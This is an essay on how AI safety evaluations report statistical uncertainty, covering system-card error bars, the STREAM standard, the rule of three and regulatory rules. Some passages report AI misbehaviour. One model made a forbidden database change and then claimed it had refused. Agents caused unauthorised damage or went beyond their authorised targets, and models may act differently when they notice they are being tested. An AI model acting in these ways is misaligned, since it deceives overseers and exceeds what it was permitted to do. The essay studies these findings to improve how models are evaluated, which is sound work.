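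Scoring software can cause differences of this kind without any change in the model. In a small experiment on one model, Singh changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from the model's text, and the score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. A standard error reported with either score would have been a few points at most.

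## Uncertainty in frontier laboratories' safety reports

The companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities and usually publish the results when they release a model. The scores come from benchmarks much like those in research papers, but the companies use them to judge whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, which can affect the safeguards they apply before release. A five-point error that could put two models in the wrong order on a leaderboard could put a model on the wrong side of that threshold.

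### From model cards to system cards

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that accompany a trained model and explain what it is for and how well it works for different groups of people. They also asked developers to explain how they had estimated the variation in their results, for example with standard deviations or confidence intervals, and to say whether a figure was an average over several runs. Their example card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, gave 95% confidence intervals calculated with the bootstrap. Laboratories that left error bars out of their model cards were therefore departing from the original proposal.

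As models became more general, model cards grew longer. Many companies now call them "system cards" and also use them to cover the filters and monitoring around the model. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) describe how leading companies use these reports to publish tests of dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. They observe that the reports often look like scientific preprints but omit basic details of method.

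### How a score supports a release decision

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines High and Critical levels of capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups many of the tests by the level they help to assess. According to the resulting decisions, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra met the Critical level for cybersecurity and the High level for biology and chemistry and for self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Sol, released with it, did not reach High for self-improvement.

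The company also uses expert assessments, so no single score determines such a decision. But many of the tests have an "indicative threshold", and the card states whether the model scored above or below it. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two months earlier, describes a test of whether the model can find 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments. The bugs had taken experienced researchers hours to days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, below the indicative threshold for High.

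That score corresponds to solving 32 of the 41 bugs. One more would have added 2.4 points, so reporting two decimal places greatly overstates the test's precision. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 63% to 88%. If the threshold were 85%, a model that could solve exactly 85% of such bugs in the long run would score 78% or less about 15% of the time, and the company would wrongly conclude it was below the threshold.

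When a developer wants to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the upper end of the interval matters most. A cautious rule would require that upper end, not just the score, to be below the threshold. With a score of 78% and a threshold of 85%, meeting that rule would take about 100 bugs instead of 41. A laboratory may not have that many suitable bugs, but reporting the interval would at least show readers how much the test can establish.

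The other common comparison is with an earlier model. A developer may argue that a new model needs no extra safeguards because it is hardly more capable than the last one, or that it is safer because it misbehaves less often. The relevant uncertainty is again that of the difference between the two models' scores.

### STREAM's item on uncertainty

McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a standard for reporting AI safety tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version covers benchmarks for chemical and biological risks. Its 28 criteria address the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the tests. One criterion is that the report gives "uncertainty measures" and specifies how many times the evaluation was run. Others are that it states the number of test items, the exact model version, and the performance of human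 experts on the same test.

An interval is hard to interpret without the number of runs, since one based only on repeated runs, like Terminal-Bench's, leaves out the draw of questions. The number of attempts can also change the score itself. Some safety tests give a model credit for a task if any of several attempts succeeds, because an attacker could also try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

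1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

OpenAI reports scores for both one attempt and four on SRE-Bench, a set of 262 tasks in analysing compiled software. With four attempts, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68.7%. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time on every task would score 25% with one attempt and 68% with four, so a reader who compared Sol's 68.7% with another laboratory's single-attempt score could badly misjudge which model was better.

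STREAM lets developers keep dangerous details out of the public report if they show them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and include a statement from that party. McCaslin and colleagues also supply a three-page template, partly to save time for staff who write these reports on tight schedules.

### Three reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate STREAM, so the companies had no chance to follow it. For most tests, two of the three researchers graded the report separately, and then all three settled disagreements together. They also sent their judgements to the companies for comment.

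All three reports included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model troubleshoots laboratory procedures. Only the Gemini report gave labelled confidence intervals for it, but that report left out the human expert scores that the other two included. As a result, none of the reports let readers see both how precise a model's score was and whether it was high by human standards.

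| Report | Labelled confidence intervals on the virology test | Human scores on the virology test | Most criteria at least partly met for any one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | No | Yes | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | No | Yes | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | No | 5 of 19 |

The report with the intervals met the fewest criteria overall. In this very small sample, error bars were a poor guide to how thorough a safety report was in other respects.

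Reed and colleagues also found a case where the format of the test mattered more than sampling error. In the o3 report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of the virology test that asked for one correct option, which suggested no increase in risk. SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the test, later used a harder version that required models to identify every correct option, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The published test has 322 questions, so this nine-point gap is more than two standard errors even without pairing the models' results by question. The single-answer version may have been too easy to separate the two models, and an interval around each 59% would not have revealed this.

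Of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues counted, 16 were partly met by at least one of the reports, so the companies could have improved a good deal by copying one another. None of the three reports included an example question. The Opus 4 report, for instance, used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Readers have little idea of what those questions required, and if a model got half of them right, the 95% margin of error would be about ±17 points.

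The comparison covers one report from each of three companies, chosen because the reports were unusually detailed. It does not show how common intervals were across the industry, or whether the companies have since changed their practice.

### OpenAI's reports in autumn 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card reports uncertainty for some tests but not others. It gives 95% confidence intervals for a test with a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. In a test with images, GPT-6 Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on hateful content, and OpenAI notes that the decline is not statistically significant. For several other tests, the card gives enough detail for a reader to calculate a rough interval. The ranges in the last column below were calculated for this report using the Wilson formula, or a standard approximation for the correlation, and treat the items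 as independent.

| Test | Items | GPT-6 Astra | Comparison | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting biology procedures | 156 questions | 48.4% | Threshold 36.4% | 41–56% |
| Predicting which virus shells will assemble | 1,100 sequences | Correlation 0.528 | Threshold 0.600 | 0.48–0.57 |
| Debugging research experiments | 41 bugs | 78.05% | Below the threshold for High | 63–88% |
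| Breaking into isolated software (Sandbox Bench) | 22 targets | 45.5% | GPT-5.6 Sol 4.5% | 27–65% |
| Attacking real software and hardware (FrontierCyber) | 226 challenges | 38.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol 15.0% | 32–45% |

The first result may be less clearly above its threshold than it looks, because the questions come in groups of three about each of 52 procedures. If the model always got all three right or all three wrong, the test would provide only as much information as 52 independent questions, and the interval would be 35% to 62%, which includes the threshold. The correct interval's width is presumably somewhere between the widths of these two intervals, and an evaluator with the results for each procedure could calculate it with Miller's clustered standard error.

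The threshold is also uncertain, because it is the 80th percentile of scores from only 12 experts. If those 12 were a random sample of such experts, there would be a 7% chance that even the best of them scored below the true 80th percentile. For three newer biology tests, OpenAI says that setting a threshold is difficult and that it relied partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. An interval around the model's score does not include the uncertainty in these thresholds.

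Sandbox Bench shows that a small test can be enough to establish that one model outperforms another. GPT-6 Astra broke into 10 of the 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol into one. If Sol's target was among Astra's ten, the models differed on nine targets, all in Astra's favour, and a split that uneven would occur by chance 0.4% of the time. If it was a different target, the split was ten to one, and the probability is 1.2%. But the test was too small to estimate precisely how often such an attack would succeed, since the interval for Astra's success rate runs from 27% to 65%.

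Another cybersecurity test, CyScenarioBench, had only ten challenges. GPT-6 Astra solved nine of them at least once, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved six. Even in the most favourable case, where Astra solved the same six as Sol and three more, chance alone would give all three extra challenges to one model a quarter of the time. The average success rate is better evidence because it uses all the attempts. Astra's was 59%, 32 points higher than Sol's.

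In some places a reader cannot make such a calculation. A table of harmful mistakes in simulated office work gives percentages without the number of tasks. Under the default confirmation policy, the rate of service disruptions was 1.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.3% for GPT-6 Astra. With 300 tasks, those rates would mean three cases and one, which is little evidence of improvement, but with 3,000 they would mean 30 and nine, which is strong evidence.

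The remark about hateful content needs similar caution, because a small test can miss a real decline. To show that the new model is no worse, OpenAI would need a one-sided version of the equivalence test in Singh's audit of compressed models.

On OpenAI's test of protein function, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40 and a version trained to answer harmful requests scored 0.35, against a threshold of 0.60. The table shows the higher score. Reporting the higher of two noisy scores tends to overstate capability, an effect known as the winner's curse, but in a safety test this errs on the side of caution. The same bias would tend to exaggerate progress if the 0.40 were compared with the 0.30 scored by GPT-5.6 Sol.

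Some of the newer tests in the GPT-6.2 card are also very small. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes the description of one that uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics and asks the model to predict whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. If answers were scored as right or wrong, a model with 50% correct would have a margin of error of about ±21 points. OpenAI calls this test exploratory and says it has no indicative threshold yet for another, a simulation of laboratory work. Readers can infer from such labels that they shouldn't rely heavily on the results, but not how imprecise the results are.

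### Outside evaluators

Companies also give outside organisations early access to their models. SecureBio tested several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra before release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a score of about 61% on the virology test, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra's. The report's chart is based on at least ten passes through the questions.

Its chart also includes four variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that shared the same underlying model but had different safeguards. They scored between about 59% and 62%, a spread about as large as the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and its predecessor. The scores exclude questions that a variant refused to answer, so the variants may have been scored on different questions, which adds to the spread and prevents a fully paired comparison. SecureBio rounded its figures and described the results across all its tests as mixed changes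 with no distinct step up, a cautious description that fits the evidence better than a claim of steady progress would.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has made an estimate with an interval its main result. It measures how long people need for each of a set of mostly software tasks, then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β(log h − log t)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and β is how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR calculates a 95% interval by resampling groups of related tasks, the tasks within each group, and the model's attempts at each task.

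In December 2025 METR estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR said it had too few long tasks to set a reliable upper limit, and that it did not think the model's real horizon was near the top of the range. People who repeated the result often mentioned only the 4 hours 49 minutes.

A simplified example shows why the upper end was so high. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and is tested on only ten four-hour tasks. If it succeeds on five of the ten, its estimated horizon, where the curve crosses 50%, is four hours. With six successes the estimate rises to about seven hours, and with seven it rises to about 35 hours.

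The UK AI Security Institute has published statistical tools as well as test results. HiBayES fits statistical models to grouped results, and another framework estimates how reliable an automated grader is while answering the main research question. A newer tool, optstop, continues testing where uncertainty is high and stops once an estimate is precise or stable enough. The usual statistics work well only if the stopping rule depends on precision. An evaluator who checked ten times during a test and stopped at the first significant difference would get a false positive about 19% of the time instead of 5%.

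Some of AISI's best-known tests use cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into through a chain of steps. AISI says the ranges have lacked active defenders and other protections found in well-defended real networks. Each range is a single test item, however many times a model attempts it. If a model succeeds in six of ten runs, the 95% confidence interval of 31% to 83% applies only to its chance of success on that network.

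AISI found that raising the limit on an agent's computing time also changes its measured ability, so a precise estimate at one limit can understate what a determined attacker would get from the same model.

### Did benchmark culture cause the gaps?

Laboratories recruit many of their staff from machine learning research, where papers often give scores without a range. These staff may naturally write safety reports the same way, and some details are consistent with this. The GPT-6 Astra card reports a "new high" of 0.728 on a test of evading the screening of DNA orders, up from 0.726 for GPT-5.6 Sol, much as a research paper would present a new record. The table of health results is also arranged like a leaderboard, with models in columns and scores in rows.

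But a shared culture cannot explain why the Gemini report gave intervals on the virology test and the other two reports didn't, or why OpenAI gives them for jailbreaks but not for office work. Teams may follow different conventions for different tests, as Simonyan and Zisserman did when they gave a range for Caltech-101 but not for ImageNet. This is plausible because many in-house teams and outside evaluators contribute to these reports, according to McCaslin and colleagues. If so, error bars were optional in the research culture, and each team decided whether to include them.

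Ignorance is a weak explanation for reporting scores without error bars. Miller, who worked at Anthropic, published his guide to error bars six months before the Claude Opus 4 report. OpenAI's Evals software can estimate standard errors. Someone at each company knew how to calculate error bars, although the people who wrote the reports may not have.

Deadlines are a more likely explanation for some of the gaps. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. A schedule like that leaves little time to write more questions, recruit human experts or repeat a long test, but it leaves enough to calculate a standard error from existing results, which takes seconds.

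A later correction is also weak evidence against deadlines as the explanation for missing error bars. On 22 September, nineteen days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI revised its health scores because the test had been set up wrongly. The corrected table gives each model's adjusted score, unadjusted score and average answer length, but no uncertainty interval. The evidence is weak because the staff who made the correction may have been busy with the next release.

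Secrecy explains other omissions better than it explains missing error bars. A published test question about biological weapons could help an attacker, and any published question could end up in the training data of later models, but an error bar doesn't reveal the questions. Secrecy does, however, prevent outsiders from making paired comparisons themselves.

The lack of peer review can't be the main cause either, since most of the peer-reviewed benchmark papers in Bean and colleagues' survey also compared results without estimating uncertainty. Reviewers could still make a difference by asking for intervals, but nobody outside a company can require changes to a system card before it is published.

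Commercial interest is the hardest explanation to assess. McCaslin and colleagues mention, as warnings, that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests and that the drug company Merck obscured data on the risks of its painkiller Vioxx. They do not accuse AI companies of anything similar. A company that wanted to appear safe might mention uncertainty mainly when a result was unfavourable, as with the decline on hateful content. However, the same card puts intervals around favourable jailbreak results and warns that a perfect score on one cybersecurity test may be inflated because the model had memorised old vulnerabilities. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

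Commercial interests could bias a company's tests of ability in either direction. A high score in cybersecurity helps to sell a model, but it can also force the company to add expensive safeguards. Launch announcements are more clearly meant to sell the model, and they have less room for detail. OpenAI announced that, in a new test, GPT-5.6 Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. In the system card, OpenAI reports a rate of 55.4% for Sol at maximum reasoning effort, on what appears to be the same test, and warns that Astra's 0% is limited evidence about other tasks.

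The explanations make different predictions, and researchers could check most of them:

| Explanation | What one would expect to find | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Research culture | The same teams leave out intervals equally often in papers and safety reports | A count that matches papers and reports by team and year |
| Deadlines | Intervals are more common when staff had more time, and later revisions add them | Dates of access, testing and publication, with successive versions of each report |
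| Secrecy | Gaps are concentrated in sensitive subjects | A comparison of biology tests with harmless ones in the same report |
| No peer review | Intervals appear when the same work goes to a journal or outside reviewers | Pairs of reviewed and unreviewed reports on the same tests |
| Commercial interest | Uncertainty appears more often beside unfavourable results | A count of intervals and significance tests, sorted by whether the result helps the company |

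The first count would be the most useful because it compares how the same people write for two purposes. If a team gives intervals in its research papers but not in its system cards, its training and research habits can't explain the omission. Drafts would be even more useful because they would show whether anyone calculated an interval and then removed it, but only the companies have them.

METR, an outside evaluator, publishes confidence intervals with its time horizon estimates, even though its staff have much the same research background as the laboratories' and also work on recent models under time pressure. This suggests that neither research culture nor haste makes it impossible to report uncertainty. The difference may be commercial, since METR doesn't sell the models it tests. But METR also exists to measure models, so its staff may care more about measurement than people whose main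 job is to release a product. Comparing METR with a company's own measurement specialists would help to separate the two explanations.

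## Safety tests that find no failures, and the rules on reporting them

Many safety tests count failures, such as harmful answers, so the best possible score is zero. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised target 0% of the time. This is a null result, meaning that the behaviour the testers looked for did not occur. As with any perfect score, the simple formula gives an error bar of zero width, so "no harmful outputs" can sound as if no uncertainty remains.

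A test that finds no failures can be good evidence that a common failure has become rare, but it is much weaker evidence about failures that were rare to begin with. The worst harms, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, would matter even if they occurred once in 100,000 requests, and a model with that failure rate would pass almost any test of ordinary size.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a share p of requests of a certain kind. The chance that it answers one request safely is 1 − p. If the answers are independent, the chance that it answers n requests safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find how high p could plausibly be after a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

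(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out for medical researchers in 1983. If none of 100 patients has a serious side effect, the true rate could still be about 3%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to AI safety tests. AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model fails on none of them, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%. (An ordinary 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% on each side, would have an upper end of 0.71%.) The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the result does not rule out a rate of 0.57%, or about 5,700 harmful answers per million such requests.

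If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the model would pass all 520 prompts with a probability of 0.999⁵²⁰, or about 59%. A second test with another 520 prompts would have the same chance of finding no failures.

### Common harms and rare ones

Kaur works in the research group of APIsec, a security company, and argues against the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. The argument compares two possibilities: that a model's failure rate is p, or that it is only half of p. A clean result on n prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

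((1 − p)/(1 − p/2))ⁿ

The table applies this to 520 prompts. The third column assumes that the evaluator began by thinking the two rates equally likely.

| Higher rate p | Chance of a clean result at that rate | Probability of the higher rate after a clean result | Prompts needed to make a clean result at that rate less than 5% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 7% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 44% | 2,995 |
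| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 49% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 49.9% | 299,572 |

A run of 520 clean answers is strong evidence about a harm that would otherwise occur once in 100 requests, but it barely changes the evaluator's opinion about one that would occur once in 10,000. If the alternative were a model that never fails, rather than one that fails half as often, the 44% in the second row would be 37%, still a small change from 50%.

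Kaur also calculates a failure rate below which no benchmark of practical size could help. If nobody can run more than 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't even halve the odds once p is below about 1 in 70,000. That threshold depends on the assumed maximum number of prompts. Nobody has good estimates of how often models would fail on the most dangerous requests, so Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger falls below the threshold.

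Kaur shows that with 520 prompts and a failure rate above roughly 1 in 750, a clean result carries more evidence than a single failure. This is less surprising than it looks. At a rate of 1 in 100, both results favour the safer possibility, because a model with that rate would typically fail about five times. A single harmful answer also proves that the model can produce one, but no number of safe answers can prove that it can't.

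Showing that a new model is safer than the last one takes more prompts than putting an upper limit on one model's failure rate. By Kaur's calculation, an evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% needs about 3,700 prompts for each model. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the evaluator would detect it 23% of the time. A company that finds no failures on those 520 prompts may therefore be justified in saying that its model fails less than 1% of the time, but not that it fails less often than the previous release.

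Besides running more prompts, a laboratory can get stronger evidence from skilled testers who adapt each attempt to the model's last answer. Kaur treats a whole campaign of this kind as one trial. Suppose, using invented figures, that such campaigns succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, as much as about 4,400 fixed prompts would at a rate of 1 in 1,000. If the campaigns also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, a failed one divides the odds by only 1.5. To measure how often its testers succeed against unsafe models, a laboratory has to try them on a model known to have the dangerous ability, and Kaur writes that almost none report how often the testers succeed.

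### Related prompts and repeated answers

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but test authors often write many prompts from a few templates. Such prompts provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Miller's clustered standard error addresses this problem for ordinary scores.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. For families of m prompts whose results have correlation ρ, it is

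1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. Dividing 520 by 1.9 gives an effective sample of about 274 prompts, which raises the rule-of-three upper bound from 0.57% to 1.1%. With 25 prompts per family, the design effect is 3.4 and the effective sample is 153.

Kaur warns that this shortcut is approximate and recommends a model in which the failure rate varies between families. For 52 families of ten with the same correlation, a beta-binomial model of this kind gives a bound of about 0.82%, so the shortcut is too pessimistic here and the ordinary bound is too optimistic. When a model passes every test, the results contain no variation, so an evaluator can't estimate the correlation from them and has to use results from other models that sometimes failed.

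Repeated answers to one prompt are related too, so a report has to choose whether to count prompts or answers. According to Kaur, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 describes a test with 328 prompts and five sampled answers to each. For four of the prompts, the model gave an answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Four out of 328 prompts is 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%.

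But the testers scored 1,640 answers, and the card does not give the number of harmful ones. If one harmful answer was enough to count against a prompt, there could have been from four to twenty, or 0.24% to 1.2% of all answers. Dividing the four prompts by the 1,640 answers mixes two units and gives the lowest rate in that range. According to the card, the model failed in about half of its answers to one of the prompts, so the failures weren't independent.

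Kaur considers the rate per answer more relevant because users receive answers. That is right for someone who asks once, but the rate per prompt is a better guide when an attacker can ask five times and needs only one success. Reporting both counts would cover both cases, and the laboratory already has them.

Few reports do this. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials, and none that indicated how strongly the trials were related.

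### Damage that appears only in some runs

AI agents can change files and databases, so a failure may be a harmful action rather than a bad answer. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) tested whether agents that cause damage do so every time they attempt the same task. Nine models worked on 20 tasks in a simulated business system, usually 8 or 16 times per task, with a fresh database for each run. A program compared the database before and after each run to find unauthorised changes.

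In one task, the agent had to stop and wait for a board to approve a change. Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a single run would show no damage 84% of the time, and a tester would need 18 runs to bring the chance of seeing no damage below 5%. The rule of three gives nearly the same number, since 3 divided by 5/32 is about 19.

On the models used to develop the test, Khurdi found 13 combinations of model and task that produced damage at least once. On average, a single run missed the damage 80% of the time. The rate across all combinations that can produce damage is probably higher, because eight runs would usually miss those where damage is rare. For three models that Khurdi had held back, the rate was 57.5%, but this came from five combinations, and Khurdi had set a minimum of eight before collecting the data. Giving more weight to combinations with more damage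 lowers the 57.5% to 49.4%.

No combination produced damage in every run. This finding, which gives the paper its title, is itself a null result, and Khurdi puts a bound on it. With none in the five combinations from the models kept aside, up to 45% of such combinations could still fail every time. (The exact formula is 1 − 0.05^(1/5). The rule of three would give 60%, because the approximation is poor for small samples.)

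Khurdi designed the tasks to make damage fairly frequent, and all of them ran in one simulated system, so the study can't show how often agents cause damage in real companies. It does show that one clean run per task is a poor test for an agent whose behaviour varies.

### Test prompts, graders and models that notice a test

Even with independent trials, the bound applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. By two measures of wording and meaning, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. The real requests came from ordinary users, so this difference doesn't make the benchmarks bad tests of deliberate misuse. Comparing the benchmarks with actual attacks would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection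 of attacks.

The bound also assumes that the grader notices every failure. If a grader catches only half of the harmful answers, finding no failures on 520 prompts gives an upper bound of about 1.15%, twice the usual figure. Khurdi found that in 12 of 16 runs of the approval task, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change but wrote that it had refused. A grader who read only the transcripts would have recorded all 12 as safe refusals.

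Finally, the model has to behave in the test as it would in use. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model's behaviour may shift when something in the prompt suggests an evaluation, and that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. If a model behaved well on all 520 prompts because it recognised them as a test, the clean result would provide no evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. Adding more prompts of the same kind would not correct for this, and neither would any formula based on the number of prompts.

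### Binding duties and advice

A developer can calculate the bound in a few seconds, so a rule requiring it would add little work. The laws that bind developers describe good testing in general terms, and the documents that mention confidence intervals are advice or proposals.

| Document | What it calls for | Force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluation with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art | Binding |
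| EU Code of Practice | Internal validity, external validity and reproducibility | Voluntary way to comply with the Act |
| California's SB 53 | Published summaries of risk assessments and their results | Binding |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Statistical analysis with a measure of uncertainty | Voluntary draft |
| International network's guide | Standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals | Advice |
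| NeurIPS proposal | Confidence intervals or similar for all numerical safety claims | Proposal |

The European Union's AI Act places special duties on providers of general-purpose models that could pose what it calls systemic risk. Article 55 requires them to evaluate these models with "standardised protocols" that reflect the state of the art, as Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) note in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. The EU's Code of Practice explains how providers can meet such duties. In its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognise that they will often have to adopt at least the state of the art.

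According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an appendix to that chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result has internal validity if it is sound for the test itself, and external validity if it holds in real conditions. A test that finds no failures could hardly demonstrate internal validity if the number of prompts is not stated. But none of the three is by itself a requirement to report a confidence interval.

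Companies don't have to follow the Code. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that they may show compliance with the Act in other ways, and that the European Commission could enforce these rules from 2 August 2026.

California's SB 53, a state law from 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The largest of these developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, together with the results. A developer could publish these results without stating their uncertainty, for example by writing that a test found no harmful outputs.

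NIST's guidance is more specific about statistics but is not binding. In January 2026 the agency published a draft, AI 800-2, and asked for comments by 31 March. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. The international network was still citing the draft in July. NIST's guide to statistical models, AI 800-3, does not require anyone to report intervals either.

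The section on statistical analysis and uncertainty in NIST's draft AI 800-2 mentions that "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to go further and recommend reporting the worst outcomes and how severe the failures were. An average with a standard error can hide a rare disaster among many harmless mistakes. The comment also asks for evaluators to run each task several times, and the researchers used five runs in their own study. Five runs can reveal that an agent is inconsistent, but if none of them fails, the upper bound on the agent's failure rate for that task is still 45%.

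NIST is also working on tests of uplift, which measure how much a model helps people do something they could not easily do without it. It published a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on 24 November and is accepting comments until 22 February.

In its guide, the international network of nine countries and the EU tells outside evaluators to report results with "appropriate uncertainty quantification, such as standard errors, confidence intervals, or credible intervals". The guide covers automated tests of ability, but it leaves out the tests in which developers most often hope to find no failures: attempts to break a model's safeguards, including automated tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.

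ISED, Canada's department for innovation and industry, makes a broader proposal in its post for the network's series, *What information should AI evaluators share?*. It says that "almost all evaluations should include confidence intervals", and gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with an interval of 74% to 89%. The post gives no example of a test with no failures, though readers may need that example more. For a model with no failures on 100 prompts, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 3% with a one-sided interval, or nearly 4% with a two-sided one.

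STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, is voluntary too.

Vishwarupe and colleagues would use peer review to enforce similar standards. They propose adding five questions to the NeurIPS checklist for papers that call a highly capable model safe enough, below a danger threshold or adequately protected. One question is whether the paper reports confidence intervals or another measure of uncertainty "for all numerical safety claims". Reviewers would flag any score without one and recommend a revision. This is stricter than the current checklist, which lets authors answer "No" if they give a reason.

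Under the proposal, authors who could not publish dangerous test material would show it to a confidential panel. If that was impossible too, they could mention the result as background but not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest starting with the checklist and later trying the panel on at most five papers a year.

The conference has not adopted the proposal, which would cover only papers submitted there. Companies publish most of their release decisions in system cards, which no conference reviews. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the credibility of peer review for their most important technical work. That may be true of a new safety method, but a company doesn't need a conference's approval to release a model.

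Even their own illustration leaves out the upper bound. It describes an imaginary model whose refusal rate on a public test rises by 23 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 26.7. For the more important claim, that the model stays below a danger threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the published summary gives the number of prompts, 2,400, but no failure count or interval. If there were no failures and the prompts were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.12%.
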